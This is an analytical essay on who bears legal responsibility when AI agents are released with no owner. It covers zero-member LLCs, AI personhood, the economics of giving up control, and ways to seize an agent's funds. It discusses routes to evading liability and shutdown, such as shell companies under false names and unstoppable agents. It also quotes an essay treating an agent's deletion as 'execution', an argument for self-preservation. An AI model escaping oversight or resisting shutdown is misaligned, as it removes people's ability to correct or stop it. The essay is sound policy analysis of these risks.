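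Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers agents that hire people through freelance websites. A courier may not know that a delivery is part of a crime and so lacks a guilty mind, and an agent has no mind in the legal sense. If the user who started the agent is anonymous, nobody knows what that user intended either. Krook recommends new offences, including strict liability for users where a risk is common knowledge. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, observes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and thinks Congress may need to act.

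The opposing view is that each of these stories begins with a human decision. The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* says that layers of automation may obscure that decision but don't erase it, though it concedes that no court has yet made this a rule. The view is especially persuasive for ownerless agents, because the people who launch them had control and gave it up, whereas Matthias was thinking of manufacturers who could not have kept it. Courts already trace blame back to earlier decisions in this way. A drunk driver who passes out at the wheel can't control the car but is still responsible for choosing to drive.

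That argument justifies blaming the launcher for something, but it doesn't show that the launcher committed the crime that the agent later carried out. A drunk driver who kills someone is usually guilty of a lesser offence than murder, but most countries have no lesser offence of releasing an agent that nobody can stop. This leaves a gap in the criminal law when the launcher had no criminal purpose and the crime requires intent. A legislature could fill it by making it an offence to launch such an agent recklessly.

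How much that would achieve depends on the teacher's other two problems. A launcher's expected bill for the harm an agent does is roughly

f × c × (the damages or the launcher's wealth, whichever is smaller)

where f is the chance that anyone finds the launcher and c the chance that a court then holds them liable. Take an agent that does $5 million of damage, a launcher with $100,000, a 10 percent chance of discovery and a 90 percent chance of losing in court. The expected bill is $9,000, less than a fifth of one percent of the damage. Perfect laws, with c at 100 percent, would raise it to $10,000, while doubling the chance of discovery would raise it to $18,000. If c is only 20 percent, however, the bill starts at $2,000, and better laws could multiply it by five. The numbers are invented, but they show what the two camps disagree about. People who see only an enforcement problem think c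 is already high. For physical damage, or a launcher who meant the agent to steal, they are probably right. For a vague instruction followed by a financial loss, they may well be wrong.

Someone also has to be willing to sue. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI. It also says that new AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report only the gravest incidents, such as those that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An agent could steal $40,000 from each of 24,000 teachers and still fall short of the $1 billion threshold.

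When the launcher is missing or poor, victims will look for someone else who can pay. Axios points out that responsibility can fall on the model's developer, the cloud company, the business that customised the agent and the user who gave it its task, and that open models make responsibility harder to divide. A developer who published a model's weights two years ago and never heard of the agent has a good defence, unlike a host that ignored twenty complaints about it. A launcher with no money can still go to prison, but prosecutors would first have to find that person and, for most serious crimes, prove intent.

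## Companies with no human members and legal personhood for AI

If a company were legally responsible for an AI agent instead of the person who launched it, victims would have a defendant, but the launcher might avoid liability. A company can own property, sign contracts and go to court even though it has no body or mind, but an AI agent can't do any of these things in its own name. *How to Sue a Robot* (Michalski, 2018) explains that the law treats robots as property, so a person harmed by one has to sue somebody else. Some lawyers think an agent could get around these limits today by running a company that has no human owners. Others want legislatures to give agents a legal status of their own, mainly to help victims.

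### Bayern's company with no members

The most flexible kind of American company is the *limited liability company*, or LLC. Its owners, called members, normally don't owe its debts, and they run it under a private contract called an operating agreement. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, saw a use for this flexibility when Bitcoin let programs hold money. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) imagined software that runs a network of vending machines and pays people to install and fill them. The software can make these payments itself, but it needs a company to own the machines.

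Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes how to set one up. A founder forms an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the software decides, transfers the software and its hardware to the company, and then leaves. This works only if four things are true:

1. One person can form an LLC alone.
2. An operating agreement can commit the company to a program's decisions.
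3. The company can own the program and the machine it runs on.
4. The company continues to exist after its last member leaves.

Nobody disputes that one person can form an LLC or that an LLC can own a computer. But Lauren Scholz, a colleague of Bayern's, has argued that a contract that defers to an algorithm may be too vague to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer contracts. He requires only that outsiders can verify what the program decided. Even an unpredictable language model could meet that requirement by signing its decisions with a private key.

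Most of the dispute is about the last premise. The main critic is the lawyer Matthew Scherer, who makes his fullest case in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons", and Scherer argues that a company without members no longer fits. Bayern answers that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the statute lets a company continue for a time with no members. Virginia even lets people form an LLC with no members, and sets no default deadline for finding one.

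Many other states follow a model law under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern thinks an operating agreement can change that period, because it isn't on the model law's list of rules that an agreement can't override. Even if he is wrong, a dissolved company continues to exist until it has settled its debts and sold what it owns, which may take years.

Bayern has the stronger argument about wording. But drafters allowed companies without members partly so that lawyers could form them in advance for future clients, and Bayern admits that this differs from the use he has in mind. Permission for a company to go without members temporarily doesn't clearly extend to going without them permanently, and Scherer expects judges to reject that result as absurd.

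Bayern replies with a story about a robot whose company buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out and sue. Bayern asks what wrong they have suffered, and who would get the house if the judge dissolved the company. He is probably right that a court would have little reason to intervene against a harmless homeowner, but it would have much more reason if the company had defrauded pensioners.

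Bayern also offers two ways to avoid relying on the disputed premise. In one, the founder forms two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and leaves both, so that each company has a member but no human members. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) doubts Bayern's reading of the New York statute and the model law but accepts that this arrangement would satisfy both.

The other approach is to keep human members who can't change anything. Bayern suggests paying 1,000 strangers a small sum to join, requiring 990 of them to agree to any change, and paying 20 of them to vote no, so that at most 980 could vote in favour. If someone asks, a court can dissolve a company whose members are deadlocked, but courts rarely do so.

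A founder needs only one state to allow any of these arrangements, because American courts apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about how it is governed. This rule is called the *internal affairs doctrine*. Bayern (2019), writing on a University of Oxford law blog, concludes that only a fundamental overhaul of business law could now prevent such companies. However, the doctrine covers only governance, so if a company formed in Virginia defrauds somebody in Texas, a Texas court can still apply Texas law to the fraud.

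### Whether such companies exist, and what the DAO laws require

There is no well-documented case of a company operating without human owners or managers, and no court seems to have ruled on one. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern says the idea already works, while granting that everything in law is open to dispute. Vanderbilt Law School's *With AI-Managed Corporations on the Horizon* also treats the legal framework as already in place. These are opinions about what the law permits, and the lack of examples is weak evidence against them because operating agreements are private and a founder could put a false member's name on a form.

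Bayern had thought that corporations, unlike LLCs, must have human directors. LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, publicly tested this by forming a Delaware corporation, BA 230, whose charter replaced the board of directors with an LLC. Delaware registered it and still listed it as in good standing in August 2017. But a registry accepts documents without deciding whether they would survive a lawsuit, and BA 230 still had a person, LoPucki, behind it.

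Several states have written laws for DAOs such as Ooki DAO. Vermont passed one in 2018 for LLCs that use a blockchain in their governance. Wyoming's better-known law of 2021 let a DAO register as an LLC and allowed an algorithm to manage it. As passed, it came with conditions that would trouble the launcher of an ownerless agent:

- The DAO had to have at least one member when it was formed.
- It had to keep a registered agent in Wyoming to accept legal papers.
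- It had to publish an identifier for any smart contract used to run it.
- If an algorithm managed it, its smart contracts had to be changeable.
- It would dissolve if it approved no proposals and took no actions for a year.

Tennessee and Utah have since passed their own DAO laws. In 2024, Wyoming added another legal form for non-profit associations, which must have at least 100 members. The first DAO to register under Wyoming's 2021 law, American CryptoFed, had human organizers, who were soon in a dispute with the federal securities regulator over the DAO's tokens.

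A founder who wanted a company without humans would therefore do better to avoid the DAO laws and form an ordinary LLC. Wyoming's DAO law requires the code to be changeable, whereas the developers of Tornado Cash made their pools unchangeable. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognizing AI as a legal person. Those laws may not stop Bayern's method, because the company is the legal person and the software only makes the company's decisions.

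### LoPucki's case that criminals would benefit most

LoPucki expects companies of this kind, which he calls algorithmic entities, to do best in crime and terrorism. Software that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom can collect the money in bitcoin, he argues, but has trouble spending it because it can't rent an office, open a bank account or sign a contract with a legitimate business. A false human identity would help, but creating one is a crime and it may be discovered at any time. A company would give the software a lawful identity, and customers expect a company's employees to change.

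He then argues that removing the human makes the company more dangerous:

- Nearly every human criminal would stop somewhere, and a program may have no such limit.
- Prison and disapproving relatives can deter a person but not a program.
- A program can copy itself into a new company in another country, whereas a human owner would have to move or find someone trustworthy to run it.

LoPucki adds that forming a company can take as little as an hour and cost as little as $70, though his own footnotes show that Delaware charged $1,000 for one-hour service. To show the value of copying, he imagines ten countries that each have a 90 percent chance of banning such companies. An agent with a company in each country would have one survive on average. But if the countries decided independently, there would be a 35 percent chance that all ten passed the ban, and in practice they would probably influence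 one another, which could make that chance higher.

Companies can also change the law that governs them without moving their business. LoPucki checked eight places, from the Cayman Islands to India, and found that all but China and Japan allowed companies to transfer in and out by at least one route. Founders could often stay anonymous too. He cites an experiment in which researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company-formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half the firms didn't ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all.

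Bayern replies that a program gains little from having its own company that it couldn't get from a willing human who already has one. He would punish the abuse and leave the company form alone, as the law does when people use ordinary LLCs to hide who owns expensive flats. Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?* (2018) argues more cynically that existing corporations already show much of the ruthless behaviour LoPucki fears. LoPucki could answer both by pointing to deterrence, since a willing human can be arrested or lose their nerve, and even the most ruthless corporation has directors who want to avoid prison.

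LoPucki's argument is less convincing about how useful the company would be. His best example of easy banking is a researcher who opened an account for a Nevada corporation with an unnotarized scan of his driving licence, which showed an old address. The bank was careless, but it still asked for a human's licence. Since 2018, American banks have generally had to identify a person who controls a company before opening an account for it. A company with no members and no managers has nobody it can truthfully name, so it has to lie, for example by using a false human identity, or depend on a hired human.

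He was partly right about the politics. A bill to make American companies disclose their real owners had been before Congress for nearly a decade, and he quoted an estimate that it had a 1 percent chance of passing. Congress passed a version in January 2021. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, so the national register now leaves out the companies he and Bayern wrote about.

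### Giving the agent a legal status so that someone can sue it

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) imagines an agent that pays for its own server, keeps running after its owner dies and then does some harm, leaving the victim with no owner to sue. The paper takes its solution from maritime law. A ship can cause great damage while its owner is abroad, hidden behind a chain of shell companies, so courts let claimants sue the ship itself. An officer arrests the ship, and if nobody settles the claim, the court sells it and pays the claimant from the proceeds.

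Leibo and colleagues think a court could treat an agent in the same way by seizing its money or "arresting" its software. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so an agent could be liable for damages without having a vote or being conscious. It only needs to be *addressable*, meaning that people can reliably identify it, contact it and make it bear consequences. Recognizing an AI as somebody with rights of its own would go much further. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) compares that option with the fictional personhood of companies.

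The comparison with ships works less well for an ownerless agent. A ship is valuable and has to enter a port, where an officer can board it. Its owner usually wants it back and offers a guarantee to get it released, so the arrest works mainly by putting pressure on the owner. Nobody would offer a guarantee for an ownerless agent, and a court may be unable to move its money without the private key.

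If a court can reach an agent's money, the government can seize it without first making the agent a legal person. American prosecutors can already bring a case against property, as they did in 2020 against about 69,370 bitcoins that a hacker had taken from Silk Road. Legal personhood would mainly help private victims, who could then sue the agent directly.

Suing an AI would also be of little use if it had no money. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, along with compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. More than 150 specialists signed an open letter against the idea, partly because it might let manufacturers escape liability. By 2020 the Parliament had dropped the idea and proposed instead that operators of high-risk AI carry insurance, with compensation of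 up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. The Commission didn't adopt that plan either.

The Italian legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has suggested giving AI agents a deposit modelled on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master let a slave manage. People who did business with the slave could generally claim against the master only up to the value of the fund. An agent's deposit would similarly assure its trading partners of some payment. But the fund also limited what the master owed, and someone launching an agent today would value a deposit because it could limit their own liability in the same way.

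### Whether the launcher could hide behind the agent

Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, responds to the objection that people would behave recklessly and leave their agent to take the blame. She argues that the law can hold both the person and the agent liable. For example, if a careless driver hits a pedestrian and a careless doctor makes the injury worse, both may be liable. Under a non-binding model code for European countries, when several people are responsible for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them. A legislature could apply this rule to an agent and the person who launched it.

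Waltermann's reply shows that the law could give agents a legal status without protecting whoever launches them. But legislatures might not write the law that way, and the most familiar artificial person, the company, exists largely to limit what its investors can lose. She also accepts that criminal law is harder, since some countries, including Germany, don't hold even companies criminally liable.

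Suppose that an agent causes $1 million of damage and holds $20,000. The victim wins in court and the court can reach the agent's money. Leaving out legal costs, and with invented sums for the deposit and the launcher's savings, the victim receives:

| Arrangement | Amount recovered | Share of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Company with no members | $20,000 | 2% |
| Legal status for the agent, with no deposit | $20,000 | 2% |
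| Legal status with a $100,000 deposit | $120,000 | 12% |
| Legal status with $1 million of insurance | $1,000,000 | 100% |
| Agent and launcher both liable; launcher found, with $300,000 | $320,000 | 32% |
| Agent and launcher both liable; launcher not found | $20,000 | 2% |

Bayern's company and the personhood proposal both give victims a defendant that has $20,000, although the company might appeal to a launcher and the proposal is meant to help victims. Waltermann's rule makes a large difference if someone finds the launcher and the launcher is liable in the first place. Otherwise it makes no difference.

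Only insurance pays the victim in full, and it would be hard for this agent to get. If the chance of such a loss were 1 percent a year, an insurer would have to charge more than $10,000 a year to break even, so the agent's $20,000 would run out in less than two years. Liability policies also usually exclude deliberate harm, so a legislature would have to require them to cover theft by an agent. An insurer would probably want to know who launched the agent and demand a way to switch it off. An agent that met those terms would no longer be ownerless.

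### Why anyone would register

Registration gives the authorities a name, an address for legal papers and a company that the state can dissolve. An agent can avoid all this by using only cryptocurrency. Xu (2026) writes in *The Agent Economy* that even agents with shell companies still depend on human directors or beneficiaries. Bayern and LoPucki dispute this as a matter of law, but it describes current practice reasonably well.

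People would register a company for an agent so that it could deal with those who don't trade on a blockchain. An agent needs a company to rent warehouses or sue customers who don't pay, but not to sell stolen data for bitcoin. Registration would attract people with lawful aims, such as someone who wants a charity to follow their instructions after their death, and fraudsters who need to look respectable. It would attract few of the launchers whom victims most need to find. A law that required agents to register and pay a deposit would have the same weakness unless hosts and payment companies refused to serve unregistered agents.

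A launcher who wanted to use a company illegally would have little need for it to last. A shell company registered under a false member's name could open accounts and collect payments for a few months. By the time a court entered judgment against the company, the agent could have moved the money to a wallet and formed another company for $70.

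## What criminals and ideologues gain and lose by giving up control

The sixth premise is that a launcher who gives up control of an agent still gets what they wanted from it. They lose the ability to collect the agent's earnings, correct it when it misunderstands its task, and call it off when it attracts too much attention, in return for what they hope is a lower chance of punishment. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the launcher wanted, and thieves and ideologues want very different things.

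### When letting go pays

Let G be the launcher's gain from the agent, p the chance of punishment, and S what the punishment would cost the launcher, in the same units as G. On average the launcher ends up with G − pS. Giving up control lowers G and may lower p, so it pays only if

(fall in p) × S > loss in G

Suppose the gain falls from 100 to 20, because the launcher can no longer collect most of the money, and the punishment, S, is 400. To make up for the loss of 80, the chance of punishment, p, must fall by more than 80/400, or 0.2. A launcher whose chance of punishment was already below 20 percent would be worse off giving up control, even if doing so removed all risk of punishment.

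The rule compares letting go only with keeping control, but a launcher can also choose not to launch an agent at all. If p falls from 0.35 to 0.10, the rule favours letting go, since 0.25 × 400 is 100. But the launcher still gains 20 and has an expected loss of 0.10 × 400, or 40, which leaves them at −20, worse off than not launching. With a gain of 20, releasing the agent is better than doing nothing only if p falls below 0.05.

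How far p can fall depends on where the evidence comes from. Let *l* be the chance that something left behind at the launch leads to the launcher, and *r* the chance, in each month of contact, that a command or a payment does. After *n* months,

p = 1 − (1 − l)(1 − r)ⁿ

Letting go immediately removes the risk from contact and leaves *l* untouched. For an agent that would otherwise stay under control for three years, with the same gains and sanction as before, the launcher's average result is:

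| Risk from the launch (*l*) | Monthly risk from contact (*r*) | Keeping control | Letting go | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.5% | 24 | 8 | Keep control |
| 3% | 1% | −30 | 8 | Let go |
| 10% | 0.5% | 1 | −20 | Keep control, barely |
| 10% | 1% | −49 | −20 | Don't launch |

These numbers are invented, and the launcher's decision depends on what they believe the real ones to be. Still, giving up control is the better choice only when contacting the agent is risky and the launch left almost no evidence. A launcher who can still shut the agent down can also run it for a few months, turn it off and disappear, much as the administrators of the drug market Evolution did. An agent that nobody can stop keeps harming people, and each new victim gives the police another reason to look for whoever launched it.

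Letting go may also change the sanction, S. Destroying the switch strengthens a negligence claim, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that a responsible director could not authorise an agent without some means of revoking its authority. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a type of claim that letting go might weaken. Employers are liable for their employees because they control how the work is done, and a business that can configure, constrain and terminate an agent probably has similar control over it. A launcher who lets go might therefore avoid being treated like an employer but look more careless. If the net effect doubled the sanction to 800, letting go in the second row of the table would be worth −4, and it would no longer be the best choice in any row.

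### Why collecting the money restores the link

The dual-wallet arrangement, in which the agent pays its developer a share of its surplus, seems to avoid the whole problem. In the rule's terms, G stays close to 100.

But p, the probability of being caught, also stays high, because the payments appear on a public ledger. A launcher who still controlled the agent could give it a new address after an exchange blacklisted the old one, but a launcher who has given up control can't, so the police can watch the same address for years. Qu and colleagues also suggest keeping some liability for people who "materially enable or benefit from deployment". Each payment would then help show that the launcher is responsible, as well as who the launcher is.

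Ilya Lichtenstein's case shows how much of a thief's risk of being caught comes from spending the money. He stole about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016 and needed nothing more from the company afterwards. Investigators followed the coins that he and his wife, Heather Morgan, tried to launder over the next five years, and arrested the couple in 2022. Most of the bitcoin was still in the wallet that had first received it. He would have been much harder to find if he had never moved any of it, but then he would have had little reason to steal it.

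Someone who releases an agent and takes nothing from it may still have left evidence when releasing it. In 2004 a German teenager, Sven Jaschan, released Sasser, a worm that spread by itself and crashed computers around the world. He earned nothing from it and could not recall it. Acquaintances who knew what he had done approached Microsoft about a reward, and police arrested him within days. Microsoft later paid two informants $250,000.

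The company offered the same sum for Conficker's author, and nobody has collected it. Machines infected by the worm, which appeared in 2008, kept checking for instructions, so its launchers evidently meant to use those machines. Chapman (2011) reports in *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers* that an alliance, the Conficker Working Group, stopped them from commanding the machines as a botnet, but the worm survived. According to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*, the group considered its inability to attribute the worm to anyone a key failure.

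Conficker's launchers thus escaped punishment but unwillingly lost control. They may have earned something first, since one version briefly installed spam software and fake antivirus programs in April 2009. After that, their enormous network of infected computers was of no use to them. A criminal who releases an ownerless agent would be choosing roughly the same position.

### Ransomware needs someone to negotiate

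Ransomware groups break into an organisation's computers, encrypt its files and demand payment for the key. Most now also copy the data and threaten to publish it. After the break-in, somebody has to estimate what the victim can afford, answer its questions, decrypt a sample file to prove that the key works, agree on a price and launder the money. Chats leaked from the Conti group in 2022 showed that it had managers and salaried staff, some of whom complained about their working hours.

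WannaCry shows how ransomware can fail to collect when its operators can't tell who has paid. The worm hit more than 200,000 computers in May 2017 and demanded at least $300 from each victim. A fault in the code directed nearly all victims to the same three bitcoin addresses, so the operators had no reliable way to match a payment to a computer. Word spread that paying didn't help. The addresses took in about $140,000, equivalent to fewer than 500 payments of $300.

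Gangs also use their control to back out of attacks. In September 2020 attackers encrypted the servers of Düsseldorf's university hospital, apparently meaning to hit the university. When police told them they had endangered patients, they withdrew the demand and supplied the key. In May 2021 the DarkSide group's attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the eastern United States. DarkSide announced that its goal was "to make money, and not creating problems for society" and promised to check its partners' targets in future. Both groups had more reason for self-interest than repentance, since a hospital in crisis or a petrol shortage brings more police attention than a ransom is worth. A group with no means of stopping its own attack would have had to let it continue.

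An AI agent could do much of the office work. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model to extort at least 17 organisations. The model helped analyse stolen financial records, choose the size of the demands and write the ransom notes. So an ownerless agent might one day run the whole business, and LoPucki worries about something similar. It might have an advantage over a human gang. Victims hesitate to pay because criminals may break their word, but a smart contract that released the key on payment would not depend on anyone's word. A threat that its author can't withdraw may also be more frightening, as long as the victim believes that paying will end it.

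All this would make money for the agent, but it would give the launcher no safer way to collect any of it. The agent's success at extortion therefore wouldn't matter to a launcher who wants an income.

Publicly documented cases suggest that attackers prefer to keep control even when AI does most of the work. In November 2025 Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude against about thirty targets. The model carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation, and people made a handful of decisions in each attack. No criminal group is publicly known to have released an AI agent and then given up the power to stop it. It is conjecture that criminals will do so, and it goes against the interests of criminals who are after money.

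### Aims that need no later control

Revenge and sabotage are different because the attacker wants only the damage and has nothing to collect. Roger Duronio, a systems administrator at the broker UBS PaineWebber, was unhappy with his bonus. Before he resigned in February 2002, he hid a program in the company's network that would start deleting files in March. It did so on schedule, without needing any contact from him after he left, and cost the company more than $3 million.

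Duronio had also tried to make money by betting that the company's shares would fall. The program did not have to send him anything, so the bet avoided the problem of the payout address. It failed anyway because the price did not fall, and prosecutors used the trades as evidence against him. He also had an obvious grudge and access to the machines, and investigators found part of the code at his home. A court sentenced him to eight years in prison.

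NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in June 2017, was sabotage on a much larger scale. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not have recovered their files by paying. It spread far beyond Ukraine, stopped the Danish shipping company Maersk from taking bookings, and reached the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. Some of that damage may have been acceptable to a government at war with its neighbour, but nobody in Moscow could correct the program after its release, even to spare Rosneft.

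Neither program was an AI agent, and neither had to pay for its own operation. Most acts of revenge are over quickly, so a simple program is enough, and it has the advantage of doing only what its author wrote. An agent would be more useful only for a long effort that has to adapt to what the target does, such as a campaign of harassment. But people are also most likely to change their minds during a long campaign, because they may reconcile with the target or learn that they blamed the wrong person.

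### When the agent's existence is the gain

Some people want nothing from an agent except its survival. If giving up control lowers their gain only from 100 to 90, then with S at 400 the chance of punishment has to fall by just 0.025 to make up for the loss. For some of them G may even rise, because an agent that somebody can switch off would not prove their point. Four sets of ideas lead toward giving up control, though few of their adherents have called for agents without owners.

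Cypherpunks, who have promoted encryption as a protection against governments since the early 1990s, come closest. Eric Hughes wrote in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993) that "a widely dispersed system can't be shut down", and that cypherpunks didn't much care whether others approved of their software. Timothy May predicted in *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, first circulated in 1988, that governments would warn about drug dealers, tax evaders and the loss of national secrets. He wrote that "many of these concerns will be valid", but he still welcomed the technology.

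A serious argument for giving up control is that a government can compel anyone who controls a system to use that control. Ladar Levison ran Lavabit, an encrypted email service that Edward Snowden used. In 2013 a court ordered him to hand over a key that would have exposed all his customers, and he closed the business. If nobody had held the key, the court could not have ordered anyone to hand it over. But Hughes was writing about software that people run because they want it, so he did not have to consider a program that has to pay for its own servers, or one that might decide on its own to rob the people it was supposed to protect.

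*Accelerationists* want technology, and AI especially, to develop as fast as possible. Marc Andreessen, the investor who gave Truth Terminal $50,000, declared in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Two founders of effective accelerationism wrote in a 2022 statement of principles that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Someone who takes that literally might regard a self-sustaining agent as a success whatever it did. Andreessen's argument supports releasing such an agent much less, because someone who wants AI to cure diseases has no obvious use for one that nobody can direct to do so.

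A third group cares about the AI's own freedom. *The Doctrine of Sovereign Sentience*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that some entities will earn moral recognition through continuity of action, memory and self-preservation, even if they have nothing like human consciousness. Once they do, deleting one becomes "not technical management, but moral execution". Its author calls it a draft and invites criticism. If the claim is right, an off switch could be used to kill somebody, and giving it up is a decent thing to do.

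Even someone who believes that deleting an agent is execution need not conclude that they should release it. Any host or payment company that an ownerless agent deals with can cut it off, and the agent stops running when its money runs out. A person with that belief would have good reason to keep paying the agent's bills, which means staying in touch with it.

The best-documented example is a work of art. In 2014 the Swiss art duo !Mediengruppe Bitnik gave a program $100 a week in bitcoin to buy random goods from an illegal online market and had them sent to a gallery in St. Gallen. The purchases included trainers, a baseball cap with a hidden camera and ten ecstasy pills. The police seized the exhibits in January 2015 and returned everything but the drugs a few months later. Prosecutors brought no charges. Domagoj Smoljo, one of the artists, had told the Guardian that "we are responsible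 for everything the bot does, as we executed the code". The work depended on the artists accepting responsibility in public while it invited people to wonder who was guilty.

### Ball's testimony

The only direct evidence that anyone intends to release swarms of self-sovereign agents is Dean Ball's 2026 statement that some well-resourced people have told him so. Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025, attributes the plans that aren't performance art to "a fanatical commitment" to the idea that computation is harmless.

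Ball is reporting what people told him directly, and through his work he meets people who could afford to do it. He also disapproves of them, and thinks such releases may one day count as crimes, "or at least grave sins". But he gives no names, number or dates, so nobody can check how many people he met, and he doesn't say how far any of them had got. People announce daring projects more often than they carry them out, and the word "fanatical" is his own. The anecdote also suits his argument that self-sovereign agents are inevitable, though the argument doesn't depend on it, because he expects some agents to escape or break free without anyone's help.

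Ball's testimony makes it reasonable to believe that some people want to release agents nobody controls, though it is too early to say that any of them will act. He does not report that they also want to escape liability, which is the other half of the strategy. A person who thinks computation is harmless would see no harm to be liable for, and an artist may want a public argument about blame. By telling Ball, a well-known writer, about their plans, they have also made liability harder to escape, since an investigator would now know to ask him.

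Wanting credit causes the same trouble. A launcher can become famous under a pseudonym, but fame makes people try to find out who is behind it. One of the two founders of effective accelerationism posted as "Beff Jezos" until December 2023, when Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and start-up founder, partly by comparing recordings of his voice. He had committed no crime, and the journalists had no power to demand records. A launcher could instead stay silent and keep a private key that would prove authorship decades later. But people who want fame are not usually that patient, and the key is evidence against the launcher if the police find it first.

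### Whether legal risk deters such people

Qu and colleagues doubt that legal risk will deter people motivated by experimentation, ideology or malice, particularly when deployment is cheap. They expect regulation to reduce releases mostly by people who obey it, and cite Truth Terminal and Spore.fun as evidence.

Those two projects are poor evidence because their makers worked under their own names, kept the means to stop their agents, and did nothing the law clearly forbade. The projects show only that people like to experiment when the legal risk is low.

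Better evidence for the claim comes from the online drug trade. The sociologist Isak Ladegaard reported in 2018 that sales on a large market rose after news of Ross Ulbricht's conviction and life sentence. The publicity may have worked as advertising. But the dealers were after money, and if Ulbricht's life sentence didn't discourage them, a fine seems unlikely to discourage a zealot.

Other evidence suggests that experimenters, at least, respond to warnings. Websites called booters let customers, many of them teenagers, pay a few dollars to knock someone offline. From December 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling young men who looked for these services that using them was illegal. *Booting the Booters* (Ben Collier and colleagues, 2019) found that attacks on British targets stopped increasing during the campaign, while attacks on American ones continued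 to climb. Sanctions also drove away most Tornado Cash users, and several builders interviewed for *Trustless Autonomy* were already worried about liability.

Xu argues that sponsors who bear full liability will keep tight control of their agents to limit it. He has in mind sponsors whom a court can find, so his argument conflicts with that of Qu and colleagues less than it seems to. They could both be right, in which case liability would reduce the number of ownerless agents, but a larger share of those remaining would come from people who don't care what happens.

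The dispute matters because American policy leans heavily on lawsuits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, while experts say that US law may not cover rogue agents. Hermes reports that CNAS wants Congress to "hold those who release sovereign agents liable for the harms that follow", and adds that liability has never yet failed and that it gave us seat belts. But seat belts became standard in new American cars mainly because of a 1968 federal regulation. Carmakers are also easy to find and have future sales to protect, which may not be true of people who release sovereign agents.

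Nobody has yet tested any of this on people who launch fully ownerless agents. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorts the incidents so far into agents breaking into systems and agents breaking out of them, and treats full escape as still hypothetical. The best available evidence therefore comes from drug dealers and bored teenagers, who are not a very close comparison.

Even if the launcher is beyond reach, the law might still influence the agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that a competent agent will refrain from harmful behaviour if the sanction would, on balance, hinder its goal. Freezing the wallet of an agent that is trying to keep running might deter it, provided the authorities identify the right agent. This would be a problem for an ideologue who released an agent to defy the government, because the government could use penalties to steer the agent and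 the ideologue could no longer steer it back.

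## How authorities and companies could stop an agent with no owner

Contrary to the fourth premise, other people may be able to stop an agent after its launcher gives up control. The agent runs on somebody's machine, spends money that somebody issues or processes, and often rents its model. A court may be able to reach the people who provide these services even when it can't reach the launcher. American courts can also rule on property whose owner is unknown, so prosecutors can try to seize an agent's savings without finding out who launched it.

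### Taking the agent's money

In *civil forfeiture*, the government brings a case against property that it connects with a crime. It publishes a notice, and anyone with a claim to the property can contest the case. If nobody does, the court normally awards the property to the government, which can pass it on to victims. Prosecutors only have to show that the property is more likely than not connected with the crime. A launcher who wants to stay hidden would find it hard to contest the forfeiture of the agent's money, because they would have to come forward to claim it.

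However, a judgment alone doesn't move cryptocurrency. In November 2020, the US government took 69,370 bitcoins from Silk Road, then worth about $1 billion, because investigators had identified a hacker who had them and who agreed to hand them over. If only the agent has the private key, it can keep spending from the wallet even after a judge declares that the government owns the wallet.

Stablecoins are easier to seize because the company that issues them doesn't need the wallet's key. In November 2023 Tether froze about $225 million of its stablecoins, which investigators had traced to romance and investment scams run from South-East Asia. American prosecutors filed a forfeiture case for the money in June 2025. An issuer can cancel frozen tokens and send the government new ones. Nobody can do this with bitcoin or ether, because they have no issuer.

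Exchanges can freeze money when someone tries to convert it through them. After the theft from Bybit in February 2025, the company offered rewards to anyone who helped freeze the stolen cryptocurrency. Two months later, its chief executive reported that exchanges and others had frozen less than 4 percent of it. Investigators had lost track of nearly 28 percent, and could still trace the rest but not seize it. One exchange, eXch, refused to help. German police seized its servers and €34 million in cryptocurrency that spring, but much of the stolen money had already moved on.

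### Cutting off domains, machines and models

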